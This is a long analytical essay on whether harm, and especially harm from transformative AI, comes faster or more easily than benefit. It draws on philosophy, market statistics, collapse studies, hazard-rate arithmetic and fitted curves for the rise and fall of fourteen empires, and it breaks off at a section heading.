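# Why destruction may outpace construction in transformative AI scenarios

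## What the claim says and how it can be measured

The idea that destruction is quicker than construction is old. The Roman philosopher Seneca wrote in *Letters to Lucilius* that "increases are of sluggish growth, but the way to ruin is rapid". People now apply the same idea to advanced artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that such systems might do great harm sooner, or more easily, than they could do an equal amount of good.

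The belief that destruction is faster than construction can affect how much risk people think they should accept from AI. A simple cost-benefit analysis multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Someone who holds this belief will object that the calculation leaves out time. They argue that if AI goes wrong faster than people can notice and correct the mistake, people lose the chance to learn from it, so they should accept less risk or move more slowly than the calculation recommends. But if AI could cure diseases and raise incomes, each year of delay also harms people, and a proverb about ruin is a poor reason to accept that harm.

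Most of the argument concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The funder Open Philanthropy, since renamed, used this definition from 2016 and found that most readers took the term to mean something much smaller. To correct them, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. In his charts, the change that followed the industrial revolution is much larger than the effects of the Black Death or the two world wars.

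The definition is still loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what would make a change "comparable" to the industrial revolution. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) offers a sharper test, which is whether machines can perform every economically valuable task better than humans, without help. Neither standard has been met yet. The looser one is more useful for the present question because it describes effects on the world rather than what machines can do, so either a catastrophe or a boom could meet it if it were large enough. It also leaves open how long the change takes.

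### Five claims in one saying

The claim that destruction outpaces construction can mean any of five things. The most literal is the *speed asymmetry*, which means that losing a given amount of something takes less time than gaining it. Anyone with a long enough record of some quantity can check this. The chemist Ugo Bardi named the pattern of slow growth followed by fast decline in *The Seneca effect* (Resilience, 2011), but he granted that many oil-producing regions declined no faster than they grew.

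*Ease of harming* is the claim that causing a given amount of harm takes less effort, skill or cooperation than producing an equal benefit. Persson and Savulescu (2024) defend this view in *On the prospects of longtermism*. Harm that is easy to cause can still be slow. For example, a factory owner needs no skill to tip waste into a river, and the damage may take decades to appear.

The claim can also mean that a harm will be complete before people can remedy it. *Response time* is the time they need to notice the harm, decide what to do and put a working remedy in place. Whether a harm counts as fast depends on who or what is responding. A harm that takes five years is fast if the remedy takes ten, but a good circuit breaker can respond in time to a power surge that lasts a tenth of a second.

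The two remaining claims concern what happens after a loss. *Recovery time* runs from the low point of the loss until whatever was damaged returns to its earlier level, and many people expect this to take longer than the loss did. An *irreversible loss* has no recovery time to measure, because nobody can undo it within the relevant period using an acceptable amount of resources.

A thought experiment shows that some of these can be true when others are not. Suppose thousands of people spend a century filling a library, an arsonist burns it down in one night, and the fire brigade arrives after the roof has fallen in. The loss was far quicker than the growth, the arsonist worked far less than the collectors did, and the harm came faster than the response. All three points are true whether or not other libraries hold copies of the books. But the texts are lost for good only if there are no copies.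 Otherwise, the city can rebuild and reprint in perhaps five years, which is much longer than a night but much shorter than a century, and little is permanently lost.

Other changes to the story affect the other claims. If the fire brigade is next door, the same match destroys only one shelf. If only an army could reach the library, and only after a two-year siege, the burning is still quick but no longer easy. If the only copies rot in a damp cellar over two centuries, the loss is slower than the growth was and anybody could have stopped it, but it is still permanent.

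Seneca's own example resembles the library with copies. He was writing about Lyons, which had burned down in a single night about a hundred years after its founding. Although the city was destroyed far faster than it was built, he did not think the loss was permanent, and he expected the citizens to rebuild it larger and safer than before.

The speed of a loss may matter less in itself than the saying suggests. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) measures harm by adding up the level of destruction over the whole time it lasts. If D(t) is the share of the library missing at time t, the harm is the integral of D(t) over time. A library that burns tonight and refills steadily over ten years is on average half empty for ten years, which makes five library-years of loss. One that empties steadily over ten years and refills steadily over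 the next ten loses ten library-years, so the slow loss is worse on this measure. The main reason to fear the fast loss is that it leaves no time to respond, whereas the slow one gives people ten years to stop it. A permanent loss is harmful for a different reason, which is that the total never stops growing.

### Choices that decide what a measurement shows

Historians tend to date a building from its first stone and its destruction from the explosion. This makes destruction look faster by comparison, because it counts the whole process of construction but only the final stage of destruction. The sociologist Barry Turner, the subject of *Barry Turner: The Under-Acknowledged Safety Pioneer*, divided disasters into stages. They start from a nominally normal state and pass through an "incubation period", in which events that conflict with accepted beliefs about hazards accumulate unnoticed.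 The precipitating event that people remember comes after this period.

Accident records fit this pattern well. Issues in Science and Technology's *Flirting with Disaster* recounts that another American plant narrowly avoided a similar accident two years before the 1979 Three Mile Island reactor accident. Before the Concorde crash of 2000, burst tyres had penetrated the fuel tanks on five earlier flights. The Concorde disaster took minutes if timed from the last burst tyre, but much longer if timed from the first warning, on the earliest of those five flights.

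The right starting point depends on the claim being tested. A fair test of whether destruction is faster than construction should either time both from their earliest cause or time only the final step of each. Under the second option, a vaccine that took thirty years of research is timed only from the morning of the first injection. To test whether people can respond to harm quickly enough, the clock should start when somebody could first have noticed the trouble, because responders could not have used the time before that.

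Percentages also make losses and gains hard to compare. An economy that shrinks by 50 percent has to grow by 100 percent to recover, which takes about 24 years at 3 percent a year. A 50 percent gain at the same rate takes only about 14 years, so the time needed for "an equal gain" depends on whether the term means an equal amount or an equal percentage. Measured in amounts, an economy that falls from 100 to 50 loses exactly what it gained in growing from 50 to 100, and if it grew at 3 percent then too, the original growth also took about 24 years. The arithmetic alone makes a percentage loss look smaller than the percentage gain that cancels it, but it does not make recovery slower than the original growth.

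Logarithms solve this problem because halving a price lowers its logarithm by as much as doubling the price raises it. In *Inverse Statistics in Economics*, Jensen, Johansen and Simonsen (2002) used them to test the speed asymmetry directly in the stock market. They converted the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2001 to logarithms and removed the long upward trend, which would otherwise shorten the wait for gains. Then, from each starting day, they counted the days until the index had first gained a set amount and the days until it had first lost that amount. They detected no difference for moves of about 0.1 percent, but at around 1 percent losses began to come sooner than gains.

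A follow-up paper, *Inverse Statistics for Stocks and Markets* (Johansen, Simonsen and Jensen, 2005), measured how long the Dow Jones, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq took to gain or lose 5 percent. In all three, the most common wait was just under 10 days for a loss and just under 20 for a gain. The paper then repeated the measurement for 21 individual companies in the Dow Jones, and the asymmetry disappeared. Averaged over the companies, the most common wait was around 5 days for both losses and gains. The paper attributes the asymmetry in the indices to cascades in which shares across the whole market move together. A whole can therefore fall faster than it rises even if none of its parts does, so the result depends on whether a researcher measures single firms or the market.

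The result also varies by index. *A Bayesian analysis of gain-loss asymmetry* (Di Iura and Terenzi, 2021) tested ten indices from 2008 to 2020 and confirmed the asymmetry for most of them. Its size ranged from almost half a standard deviation for the Dow Jones to about 0.04 for Brazil's Bovespa, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The pattern appeared to be reversed in the VIX, an index of the turbulence that investors expect, with rises coming faster than falls. Since a rising VIX is bad news, this is probably the same asymmetry, but it shows that "up" and "good" need separate labels.

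Even where the effect is clear, a factor of two is far smaller than the difference between one night and a century. Share prices also reflect what people will pay, so they can rise without anyone building anything. The factor of two is therefore weak evidence about cities or states.

The first difficulty in measuring collapse is deciding what counts as one. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Tainter (1988) says that a society has collapsed only if it loses a substantial part of its social and political structure within "no more than a few decades". He classes slower or milder losses as weakness and decline. In *Unifying Research on Social–Ecological Resilience and Collapse*, Cumming and Peterson (2017) study ecosystems together with the societies that depend on them. They also require a fast loss, typically within a human generation of about 25 years, but add that the consequences must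 last longer than a generation or well beyond the system's usual dynamics. A system that recovers quickly therefore has not collapsed. Both definitions are sensible for their purposes, but cases chosen to meet them can't be used to show that collapses are fast and recoveries slow, because both definitions require a fast loss and the second also rules out a quick recovery.

Writers apply these requirements loosely, which makes the record even harder to interpret. Cumming and Peterson's list of events that others have called collapses includes Detroit's loss of about 60 percent of its population over some sixty years. John Michael Greer objects in *How Civilizations Fall* that many of Tainter's own examples unfolded over centuries.

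A definition of collapse can also settle in advance whether a collapse was bad. Researchers often define collapse as the break-up of a hierarchy or a system of government. The University of British Columbia's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* points out that the end of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century then qualifies, though most people would celebrate it. It instead proposes defining collapse as the loss of a society's collective capacity to meet basic needs. This definition ties collapse to harm, and it would exclude some of the most famous collapses if ordinary people's basic needs were still met.

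Even with a good definition, the sample can mislead. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits one family of curves to fourteen empires that rose and fell, so it cannot show how often growth ends without a fall. *Candidacy and Trigger* (2026) is better designed for that purpose because it compares 29 historical collapses with 60 stable cases. The cleanest way to measure the speed asymmetry would be to choose cases by the size of the loss alone, before looking up how long each loss took.

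### Hazard rates and discounting

The speed of a catastrophe says nothing about its likelihood. A loss may take one night once it starts, and start once in ten thousand years. To express the likelihood, researchers use the *hazard rate*: the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, applies it to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Hazards add up over time to a cumulative hazard H, and the probability P that the event happens within the period is

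P = 1 − exp(−H).

If the hazard is 1 percent a month for a year, H is 12 × 0.01 = 0.12, and P is about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months matters only if the earlier months passed safely. If the same monthly rate persists for five years, P reaches about 45 percent, so a small monthly hazard can produce a large cumulative risk without rising.

Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Gan also separates two sources of danger. *State hazard* builds up with time spent at a level of AI capability, and *step hazard* comes with each advance to a higher level. *Pacing*, or deliberately limiting how fast AI capability or its use grows, spreads the same advance over more months, which adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. On this account, slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make the systems safer.

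*Discounting* means giving a benefit or harm less weight the later it comes, usually by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3 percent a year, a benefit due in 24 years weighs about half as much as the same benefit today. The choice of rate strongly affects the weight of permanent losses. Without discounting, a loss that continues forever adds up to infinity, and *The Precautionary Principle* concludes from this that no possible gain can offset even the smallest chance of ruin. At 3 percent, losing one unit a year forever weighs about as much as losing 33 units now, which is a large but finite loss that can be compared with possible gains.

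Some of the open questions are factual. Is harm easier to cause than benefit when the people defending against harm have the same tools as the people causing it? Did states, economies and ecosystems fall faster than they rose, and how long did those that recovered take? How soon could AI deliver benefits on the scale of an industrial revolution, how soon could it do catastrophic harm, and could anyone respond in time? The other questions are matters of judgement that even a perfect record would not settle. How much extra weight does an irreversible loss deserve, given the *option value* of keeping a choice open until more is known? What risk of catastrophe is worth running for the benefits? Given the answers to both, how fast should people develop and deploy advanced AI?

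## Is it easier to harm than to benefit?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu have argued since 2008 that people can harm each other more easily than they can benefit each other. Their *Summary of Unfit for the Future* (2015), which condenses their book, builds a larger argument about science on this claim. Scientific progress increases what people can do, so it increases the harm that a careless or malicious minority can cause. Persson and Savulescu conclude that people need to become morally better, with the help of drugs or genetic changes if education is not enough. There would be much less reason for alarm if new tools made it as easy to do good as to do harm.

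### From fragile systems to easy harm

Persson and Savulescu's first premise is that a well-functioning system, such as a body or an ecosystem, needs many parts to work together. Damage to one part can stop the whole system, whereas keeping it going requires maintaining every part. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013), they compare a human life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes a single card.

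If that is right, someone who wants to do damage needs to find only one weak part. Someone with another goal may break a part that other people depend on, either as a means to that goal or as a side effect. Mistakes are also more likely to disturb a working system than to improve it. The argument therefore doesn't depend on many people being malicious.

Their standard example is a driver in a crowded city. On any day the driver could kill a number of people by ploughing into a crowd, but could almost never save as many. The driver could save that many only if their lives were already in danger and the driver happened to be able to remove the threat.

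The bioethicist John Harris (2010) thinks it is absurd to claim that harming is easier than benefiting. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, he points to Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit in December 2009. Schuringa probably saved all 290 people on board. Anyone who raises the alarm at a burning school may save as many. These cases show that a rescue can be as quick and easy as a killing once a threat exists. But the driver example is about how often the opportunity arises, and these cases don't show that chances to save people are as common as chances to kill them.

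Charity is a harder case for Persson and Savulescu, because people in rich countries can give money every day. They accept an estimate that most such people could save 1,350 lives over a lifetime by donating to the most cost-effective agencies. But they reply that donors can do this only because the world is very unequal and other people have already built the agencies. They argue that a fair comparison would remove the laws that deter killing and add "harm agencies" that sold it cheaply. However, other people also built the driver's car. The comparison suggests that how easy it is to harm or benefit people depends partly on institutions, since charities make it cheaper to save lives and laws deter killing.

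Persson and Savulescu also argue that even if saving a life were as easy as taking one, it would do less good than the killing does harm. They reason that killing is enough to remove a person's whole future, whereas a rescue is only one of countless conditions for having that future. This step is weaker because they define a benefit as making someone better off than they would have been without the action, and by that measure the rescue does as much good as the killing does harm. If a woman would have died today but instead lives another forty years, her rescuer has given her the same forty years that a murderer would have taken.

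Harris similarly argues that whoever stops a person from setting off a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as that person could have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu answer that the rescuer can't protect the world from tomorrow's threats, whereas the destroyer can make sure the world ends. That is true, but the future that the destroyer would take away was exposed to the same threats.

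### Redundancy and repair

Whether damage to one part stops the whole depends on how the parts are connected. Suppose a machine has 1,000 parts, each of which works 99.9 percent of the time, and the parts fail independently. If the machine needs all of them, the chance that it works at a given moment is

0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37.

A machine built from excellent parts is therefore broken most of the time. Now suppose the builder gives each part an independent spare. A part and its spare are both out of order only 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, or one time in a million, so the chance that the machine works is

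(1 − 0.001²)^1000 ≈ 0.999.

A system with many parts can be reliable if the parts have spares that fail independently. If one failure in ten disables both a part and its spare, for example because they share a power supply, the machine works only about 90 percent of the time.

Redundancy protects against accidents much better than against sabotage. A part and its spare rarely fail together by accident, but a saboteur can choose to break both. If a system needs 1,000 parts and has a spare for each, the builder has to supply 2,000 parts and the saboteur has to break only two, so deliberate harm still takes far less work.

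A related argument is based on the number of ways things can be arranged. Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, and only one of these is alphabetical. Someone who shuffles the books blindfolded will almost certainly leave them out of alphabetical order, whatever order they started in. Persson and Savulescu apply this reasoning to accidents. If things can go badly in many more ways than they can go well, unplanned effects will usually make things worse. They worry most about advanced technology and the combined actions of huge numbers of people, because the effects are hard to foresee.

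Counting working and failed arrangements is misleading if every departure from the best arrangement counts as a failure. A shelf with two books swapped is almost as useful as a perfect one. The count also leaves out that many systems recover from disturbance, as when bodies heal cuts, forests regrow after fires and companies replace people who leave. The argument that harm is easier than benefit is strongest for damage too large or too sudden to repair.

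Fragility also hinders people who want to do harm, because large-scale harm usually requires a working system of its own. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) describes the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, some of whose members tried to bring about the apocalypse. He writes that the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, some with significant scientific expertise, and that police, according to one historian, found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. A weapons programme, like a hospital, has many parts that can fail, so the example of the driver and the crowd is a poor guide to how easily somebody could kill millions.

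### Weapons, vaccines and fertilizer

Persson and Savulescu claim that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument that could do comparable good. The smallpox vaccine is an obvious candidate for such an instrument. Smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century, and in 1967 it still threatened 60 percent of the world's population. The World Health Organization then ran an intensified vaccination programme that eradicated the disease within about ten years.

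Harris points out that a permanent preventive measure keeps saving lives every year. The 300 million deaths average about 4 million a year over the 77 years to 1977. At that rate, eradication would have prevented about 190 million deaths by 2026. This figure is rough, partly because vaccination had already reduced the toll in many countries before the programme began.

Synthetic nitrogen fertilizer, produced industrially since 1913, may be a greater benefit still. By common estimates, crops grown with it feed around four billion people, nearly half the world's population. The same chemistry also supplied explosives for the First World War, so one invention can greatly increase the power to do both good and harm.

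Vaccines and fertilizer have done much more good so far than nuclear weapons have done harm. The two atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Japan killed perhaps 200,000 people. But the claim that it is easier to harm than to benefit is about what technologies could do, and the world had some 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. No beneficial technology would let a few people save hundreds of millions of lives in a day.

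Persson and Savulescu make a similar reply about smallpox. Eradication required sophisticated medical research and a programme that covered every country, whereas a group could start a global epidemic much more quickly by releasing the virus at major airports. Colonial settlers spread the disease with infected blankets long before anyone knew how to eradicate it.

Harris objects that this counts the years of research behind a vaccine but not the centuries behind a modern gun. In 2007 a gunman killed 32 people at Virginia Tech in a couple of minutes, and Harris notes that giving 32 children polio vaccine on sugar lumps would take about as long. The objection about research time is fair, but comparing doses with deaths is not, because most of those children would never have died of polio, so 32 doses save far fewer than 32 lives. Causing harm can also still require much less cooperation. One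 country that refused to take part in eradication could have kept smallpox alive, but a small group could bring it back.

### What people want

The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he argues that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. Even those who commit atrocities usually want something else, such as power. He infers that the best possible future is much more likely than the worst, and that this gives some reason to expect the future to be good overall.

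Persson and Savulescu accept that motives differ in this way but reject the inference. Comparing the two extremes leaves out everything in between, and a moderately bad future could be the most likely. People also favour themselves and those close to them, so they may do great harm to strangers for a small gain. A government could use nuclear weapons to gain power without wanting the deaths for their own sake. Harm can also come from accidents, which require no bad motive.

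This reply shows that good intentions don't guarantee good results, but it doesn't show that harm will outweigh benefit. Motives also affect what happens after an accident. People have reason to keep a lucky discovery and to stop doing something that turns out to hurt them, so unintended harms tend to be shorter-lived than unintended benefits. This holds only if people notice the harm in time to undo it and those who can stop it care about the victims.

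Persson and Savulescu compare further scientific progress to a lottery with a 1 percent chance of losing everything and a 2 percent chance of a small gain. They think entering it would be almost crazy. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), replies that the gains look small only to people who already live well. For people who face disease or crop failure, they could be very large. She adds that people may need new technology to survive threats such as climate change, and that Persson and Savulescu's remedy, moral enhancement, depends on further science. Harris likewise stresses that people die from preventable causes while progress is delayed.

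Persson and Savulescu reply that they called scientific progress worse only "in one respect". But they also speculate that technology became harmful on balance around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to end all worthwhile life on Earth, and that it will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly. Fenton and Harris are right that the ease of harming cannot by itself settle whether technology is harmful on balance. The answer also depends on the size of the benefits and the danger of going without them.

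### One invention could be enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks invention has so far been overwhelmingly positive. The world's population has grown about a thousandfold in ten thousand years, and incomes and life expectancy have risen over the last two centuries. But he thinks humanity has avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

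Bostrom's main illustration is "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb later turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if it had been enough to send an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. If he gave his colleagues no reason to stop publishing, they would probably carry on, and if he explained the danger, he would spread the idea himself. A government could close physics departments and ban the manufacture of glass, but some of the expelled students would work out why, and old panes would remain everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities. Bostrom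 concludes that it was only by luck that nuclear weapons turned out to be difficult to build.

The *vulnerable world hypothesis* generalizes this. It holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve global cooperation problems. People also have diverse motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. "Devastation" here means that at least 15 percent of the world's population dies, or that global economic output falls by more than 50 percent for more than a decade.

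Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis doesn't depend on Persson and Savulescu's general claim, because even if nearly every invention made it easier to do good than harm, one exception could be enough. It also doesn't imply that civilization is doomed, since a protective technology or better governance might remove the danger.

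Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars. Energy therefore accounts for very little of a bomb's cost, and it is hard to rule out an undiscovered, cheaper way to build one. Nielsen calls such inventions "recipes for ruin".

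Nielsen argues that chance explores only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange matter, whereas people who understand the science can search for dangerous ones deliberately. So the fact that ruin hasn't happened by accident doesn't show that it would be hard to cause on purpose. Deliberate search also limits the argument from counting arrangements, because weapon designers and vaccine researchers don't choose arrangements at random.

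Nielsen contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that it is extremely unlikely any capabilities will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even under present forms of government. He notes that nobody can test either view in the usual way, because both concern technologies that don't exist yet. The danger of a technology also depends on its surroundings. Fire is easier to deal with in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials, and a virus is less dangerous to people who are immune to it.

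In his 2025 essay, Nielsen argues that AI far more capable than people could discover recipes for ruin sooner and reduce the expertise needed to use them. He thinks the best reply is that institutions would adapt, for example by controlling the equipment used to make viruses, and that defenders would have advanced AI too. He expects this to work in the short term but doubts that institutions could keep up with a sudden jump in capability.

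### Why ease does not settle frequency or speed

A simple model shows how ease, motive and defence combine. Let N be the number of people who could carry out a catastrophic attack, m the share of them who try in a given year, and d the share of attempts that defenders stop. The expected number of successful attacks per year is

N × m × (1 − d).

Suppose 1,000 people have the ability, one in a million of them tries each year, and defenders stop 99 percent of attempts. Under the model, the expected rate is one success every 100,000 years. If a new technology gives the same ability to 100 million people, the rate rises to one a year. If defenders also improve and stop 99.99 percent of attempts, it falls to one a century. These numbers are invented, but they show that easier harm can be disastrous without any change in human nature, and that better defence can offset much of the increase. The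 model leaves out accidents, which depend on how careful people are rather than on intent to attack.

There is little evidence on trends in harm. In a blog post also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson is sceptical of the common warning that small groups can do more and more damage with bombs, germs, computer hacking and other means. He has yet to see a data series that shows such a trend for any of them. The lack of such data doesn't rule out a future black ball, but it is a reason not to assume that harm has been growing just because the tools have improved.

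The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould separated how often people do harm from how much harm they can do. In *The Great Asymmetry* (1998), he guessed that people perform 10,000 small acts of kindness for each rare moment of cruelty, but thought that one such moment could balance them all. He argued that this is because people can build complex systems only step by step but can destroy them in a tiny fraction of the time.

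That explanation concerns speed, but something that happens quickly can still be hard to bring about. A demolition crew can bring down a stadium in seconds, but only after months of expert preparation.

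## How past states and populations rose and fell

Something that is easy to destroy can still take centuries to fall, so the claim that destruction is faster than construction needs its own evidence. Past states and populations are a good source because historians and archaeologists have dated the growth and decline of hundreds of them. Many empires shrank faster than they grew, but the typical difference is closer to a factor of two than a hundred. Prehistoric populations show no clear difference between the speeds of growth and decline.

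### Why decline might be faster than growth

Ugo Bardi, who named the *Seneca effect*, also proposed a cause for it. In his 2011 essay for Resilience, he built a model out of "stocks", which fill and empty like water in a bathtub. One stock is a resource that doesn't renew itself, such as oil. Another is the economy that uses it. The economy grows by consuming the resource, and it consumes more when it is larger and when more of the resource remains. If R is the remaining resource and C is the size of the economy, then

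production = k × R × C,

where k is a constant.

With only these two stocks, production falls as gradually as it rises. Suppose the resource starts at 1, the economy starts close to zero and nothing is wasted. Everything that leaves the resource then enters the economy, so C equals 1 − R and production is k × R × (1 − R). Production is 0.09k both when a tenth of the resource has gone and when only a tenth remains. Production is also the rate at which the resource runs down. It therefore takes as long to fall between any two levels as it took to rise between them, and its graph over time is a symmetrical bell curve.

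The steep decline appears when Bardi adds a third stock, which he calls pollution. He uses the word for anything that the economy generates and that later drains it, including poisoned water, global warming and war. The economy now changes at each step by

k1 × R × C − k2 × C × P − w × C,

where P is the amount of pollution and w is the share of the economy that wears out. In one of Bardi's runs, k1 is 0.03, k2 is 0.3 and w is 0.01. At the start R is 1 and P is almost zero, so the economy grows by about 2 percent a step. Suppose the resource later falls to 0.4 and pollution rises to 0.2. The economy then gains 1.2 percent a step from the resource, but it loses 1 percent to wear and 6 percent to pollution. It shrinks by almost 6 percent a step, about three times as fast as it first grew. Without pollution it could never shrink by more than 1 percent a step, even if the resource ran out completely.

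The timing of pollution's drain on the economy matters as much as the drain itself. A drain present from the start would slow growth as well as speed up decline. But pollution grows by drawing on the economy, so it can't become large until the economy has. The drain is therefore heaviest when the resource is already running short.

Bardi notes that a stock of bureaucracy would have the same effect in his model as pollution, which connects the model to Joseph Tainter's explanation of why societies collapse. Tainter argues that societies solve their problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and specialists, whom other people have to support. The early additions bring large benefits, but later ones bring less and less. A state's first frontier garrison may protect a rich province, but later garrisons cost just as much and protect less valuable land. Eventually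 the state gets so little for its spending that it has nothing in reserve for the next drought or invasion.

Diminishing returns explain why growth stops, but not why decline should be fast. A state that could dismiss each garrison as soon as it stopped being worth its cost might shrink as gradually as it grew. In *Toward a General Theory of Societal Collapse*, Bardi, Falsini and Perissi (2018) suggest that decline is faster because the economy builds up a bureaucracy and then has to maintain it, even as the resource the economy depends on runs out. In their model, halving the bureaucracy during the decline doesn't restore the production that a bureaucracy of that size supported during the growth, because the resource that made it possible is gone.

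The historical evidence for this mechanism is thin. The Roman denarius lost much of its silver between the first and third centuries, which Tainter attributes to the rising cost of the Roman state. Bardi and colleagues reply that Rome's mines in Spain may also have been running out, a possibility Tainter doesn't mention in his 1988 book. The loss of silver is consistent with both explanations.

The model is also flexible enough to fit almost any history. With other constants, it produces a decline slower than the growth, which Bardi calls the "anti-Seneca" effect. Better technology for extracting the resource makes the decline steeper, and cleaner technology makes it gentler. Bardi argues that some oil regions declined no faster than they grew because their producers could move elsewhere and never had to pay for their pollution. He may be right, but then the model predicts a fast decline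 only where the third stock drains the economy heavily, and nobody has measured that stock for most past societies. In Resilience's *The Way Nature Works* (2017), Bardi nevertheless describes the pattern as "very common, even universal", a claim that needs evidence from many cases.

### Fourteen empires

Roman and colleagues turned Tainter's idea into a formula and fitted it to the territory of fourteen empires. They assume that the burden of running an empire grows exponentially until it outweighs the drive to expand. They call this burden the "chronophage", or time-eater. The size of the empire at time t is

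x(t) = xmax exp(s + sa(t − tmax) − s exp(a(t − tmax))),

where xmax is its greatest size, tmax is the date of that peak, and a is the rate at which the burden grows. The remaining number, s, is the empire's initial rate of expansion divided by a, and it controls how lopsided the curve is.

To see how, let u = a(t − tmax), which is time measured from the peak in units of 1/a. The empire is at half its greatest size when

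exp(u) − 1 − u = 0.693/s,

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. The left side grows faster after the peak than before it. It is 0.72 at u = 1 but only 0.37 at u = −1, so an empire with a small s loses territory much faster than it gained it. Close to the peak the difference almost vanishes, with 0.0052 at u = 0.1 and 0.0048 at u = −0.1. If s is large, the empire reaches half its size while u is still tiny, and the curve is nearly symmetrical.

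For the British Empire, s is small, at 0.187, and a is 0.0705 a year. The right side of the equation is 3.71, which gives u = −4.70 on the way up and u = 1.89 on the way down. Dividing by a shows that the empire took about 67 years to grow from half its greatest size to its peak in 1923, and about 27 years to fall back to half. For the Islamic Caliphate, s is 692 and a is 0.000531, and the same calculation gives about 84 years in each direction.

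The table compares the two ways of measuring each empire. The middle columns show the years of data before and after the peak, and the last column shows the result of the half-size calculation on the fitted curve.

| Empire | Data | Peak | Years of data before peak | Years of data after peak | Fitted years, half size to peak / peak to half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 1600–1980 | 1923 | 323 | 57 | 67 / 27 |
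| French | 1815–1980 | 1933 | 118 | 47 | 39 / 23 |
| Spanish | 1482–1975 | 1768 | 286 | 207 | 110 / 53 |
| Portuguese | 1200–1975 | 1823 | 623 | 152 | 99 / 73 |
| Qing and Republic of China | 1600–1979 | 1824 | 224 | 155 | 126 / 77 |
| Mongol | 1200–1400 | 1292 | 92 | 108 | 58 / 54 |
| Islamic Caliphate | 622–945 | 747 | 125 | 198 | 85 / 84 |
| Seljuk | 970–1194 | 1092 | 122 | 102 | 47 / 46 |
| Mughal | 1519–1798 | 1655 | 136 | 143 | 69 / 62 |
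| Delhi Sultanate | 1040–1398 | 1315 | 275 | 83 | 80 / 56 |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–1945 | 1942 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 / 1.8 |
| Imperial Japan | 1895–1945 | 1944 | 49 | 1 | 5.3 / 0.5 |
| Napoleonic France | 1795–1815 | 1811 | 16 | 4 | 9.5 / 3.1 |
| Italian | 1882–1947 | 1935 | 53 | 12 | 26 / 6 |

For eleven of the fourteen empires, the data cover fewer years after the peak than before it. The other three, the Mongol Empire, the Caliphate and the Mughal Empire, fell no faster than they rose by this measure. The size of the asymmetry depends heavily on the measure. The British Empire took almost six times as long to rise as to fall if the count starts in 1600, when it had hardly any colonies, but two and a half times as long if measured from half its peak size. For the median empire in the last column, the fall was about one and a half times as fast as the rise.

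The last column can't test the speed asymmetry, however, because the formula makes every decline at least slightly faster than the rise, whatever the value of s. The curve is close to symmetrical only when s is very large, so the Caliphate's s of 692 may mean that it declined more slowly than the formula allows. The good fit shows that a curve of this shape can describe the fourteen empires, but not that a curve with a slower decline would describe them worse.

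Problems with the data can make declines look either slower or faster than they were. Roman and colleagues smoothed out several sudden drops that they thought came from how the areas were recorded. In the original figures, Portugal lost 90 percent of its territory between 1820 and 1822, and the Mongol Empire shrank from 24 to 11 million square kilometres between 1309 and 1310. At least the Portuguese drop was largely real, since Brazil declared independence in 1822, so smoothing it out makes the decline look slower than it was. But the historical compilations also tend to record an empire's greatest extent just before a major contraction, which can make a long retreat look like a sudden collapse.

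Some evidence suggests that the burden did grow. Britain's Colonial Service went from about 1,000 overseas officers in 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954. This growth of 5 to 7 percent a year is close to the 7 percent the formula gives for Britain. But more than half of those posts appeared after 1938, when the empire was already past its peak, so the extra staff may have been a response to its troubles rather than a cause. For Nazi Germany, the paper uses a different measure, the square root of economic output. It is hard to conclude much from the formula matching such different quantities.

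### Empires that the formula leaves out

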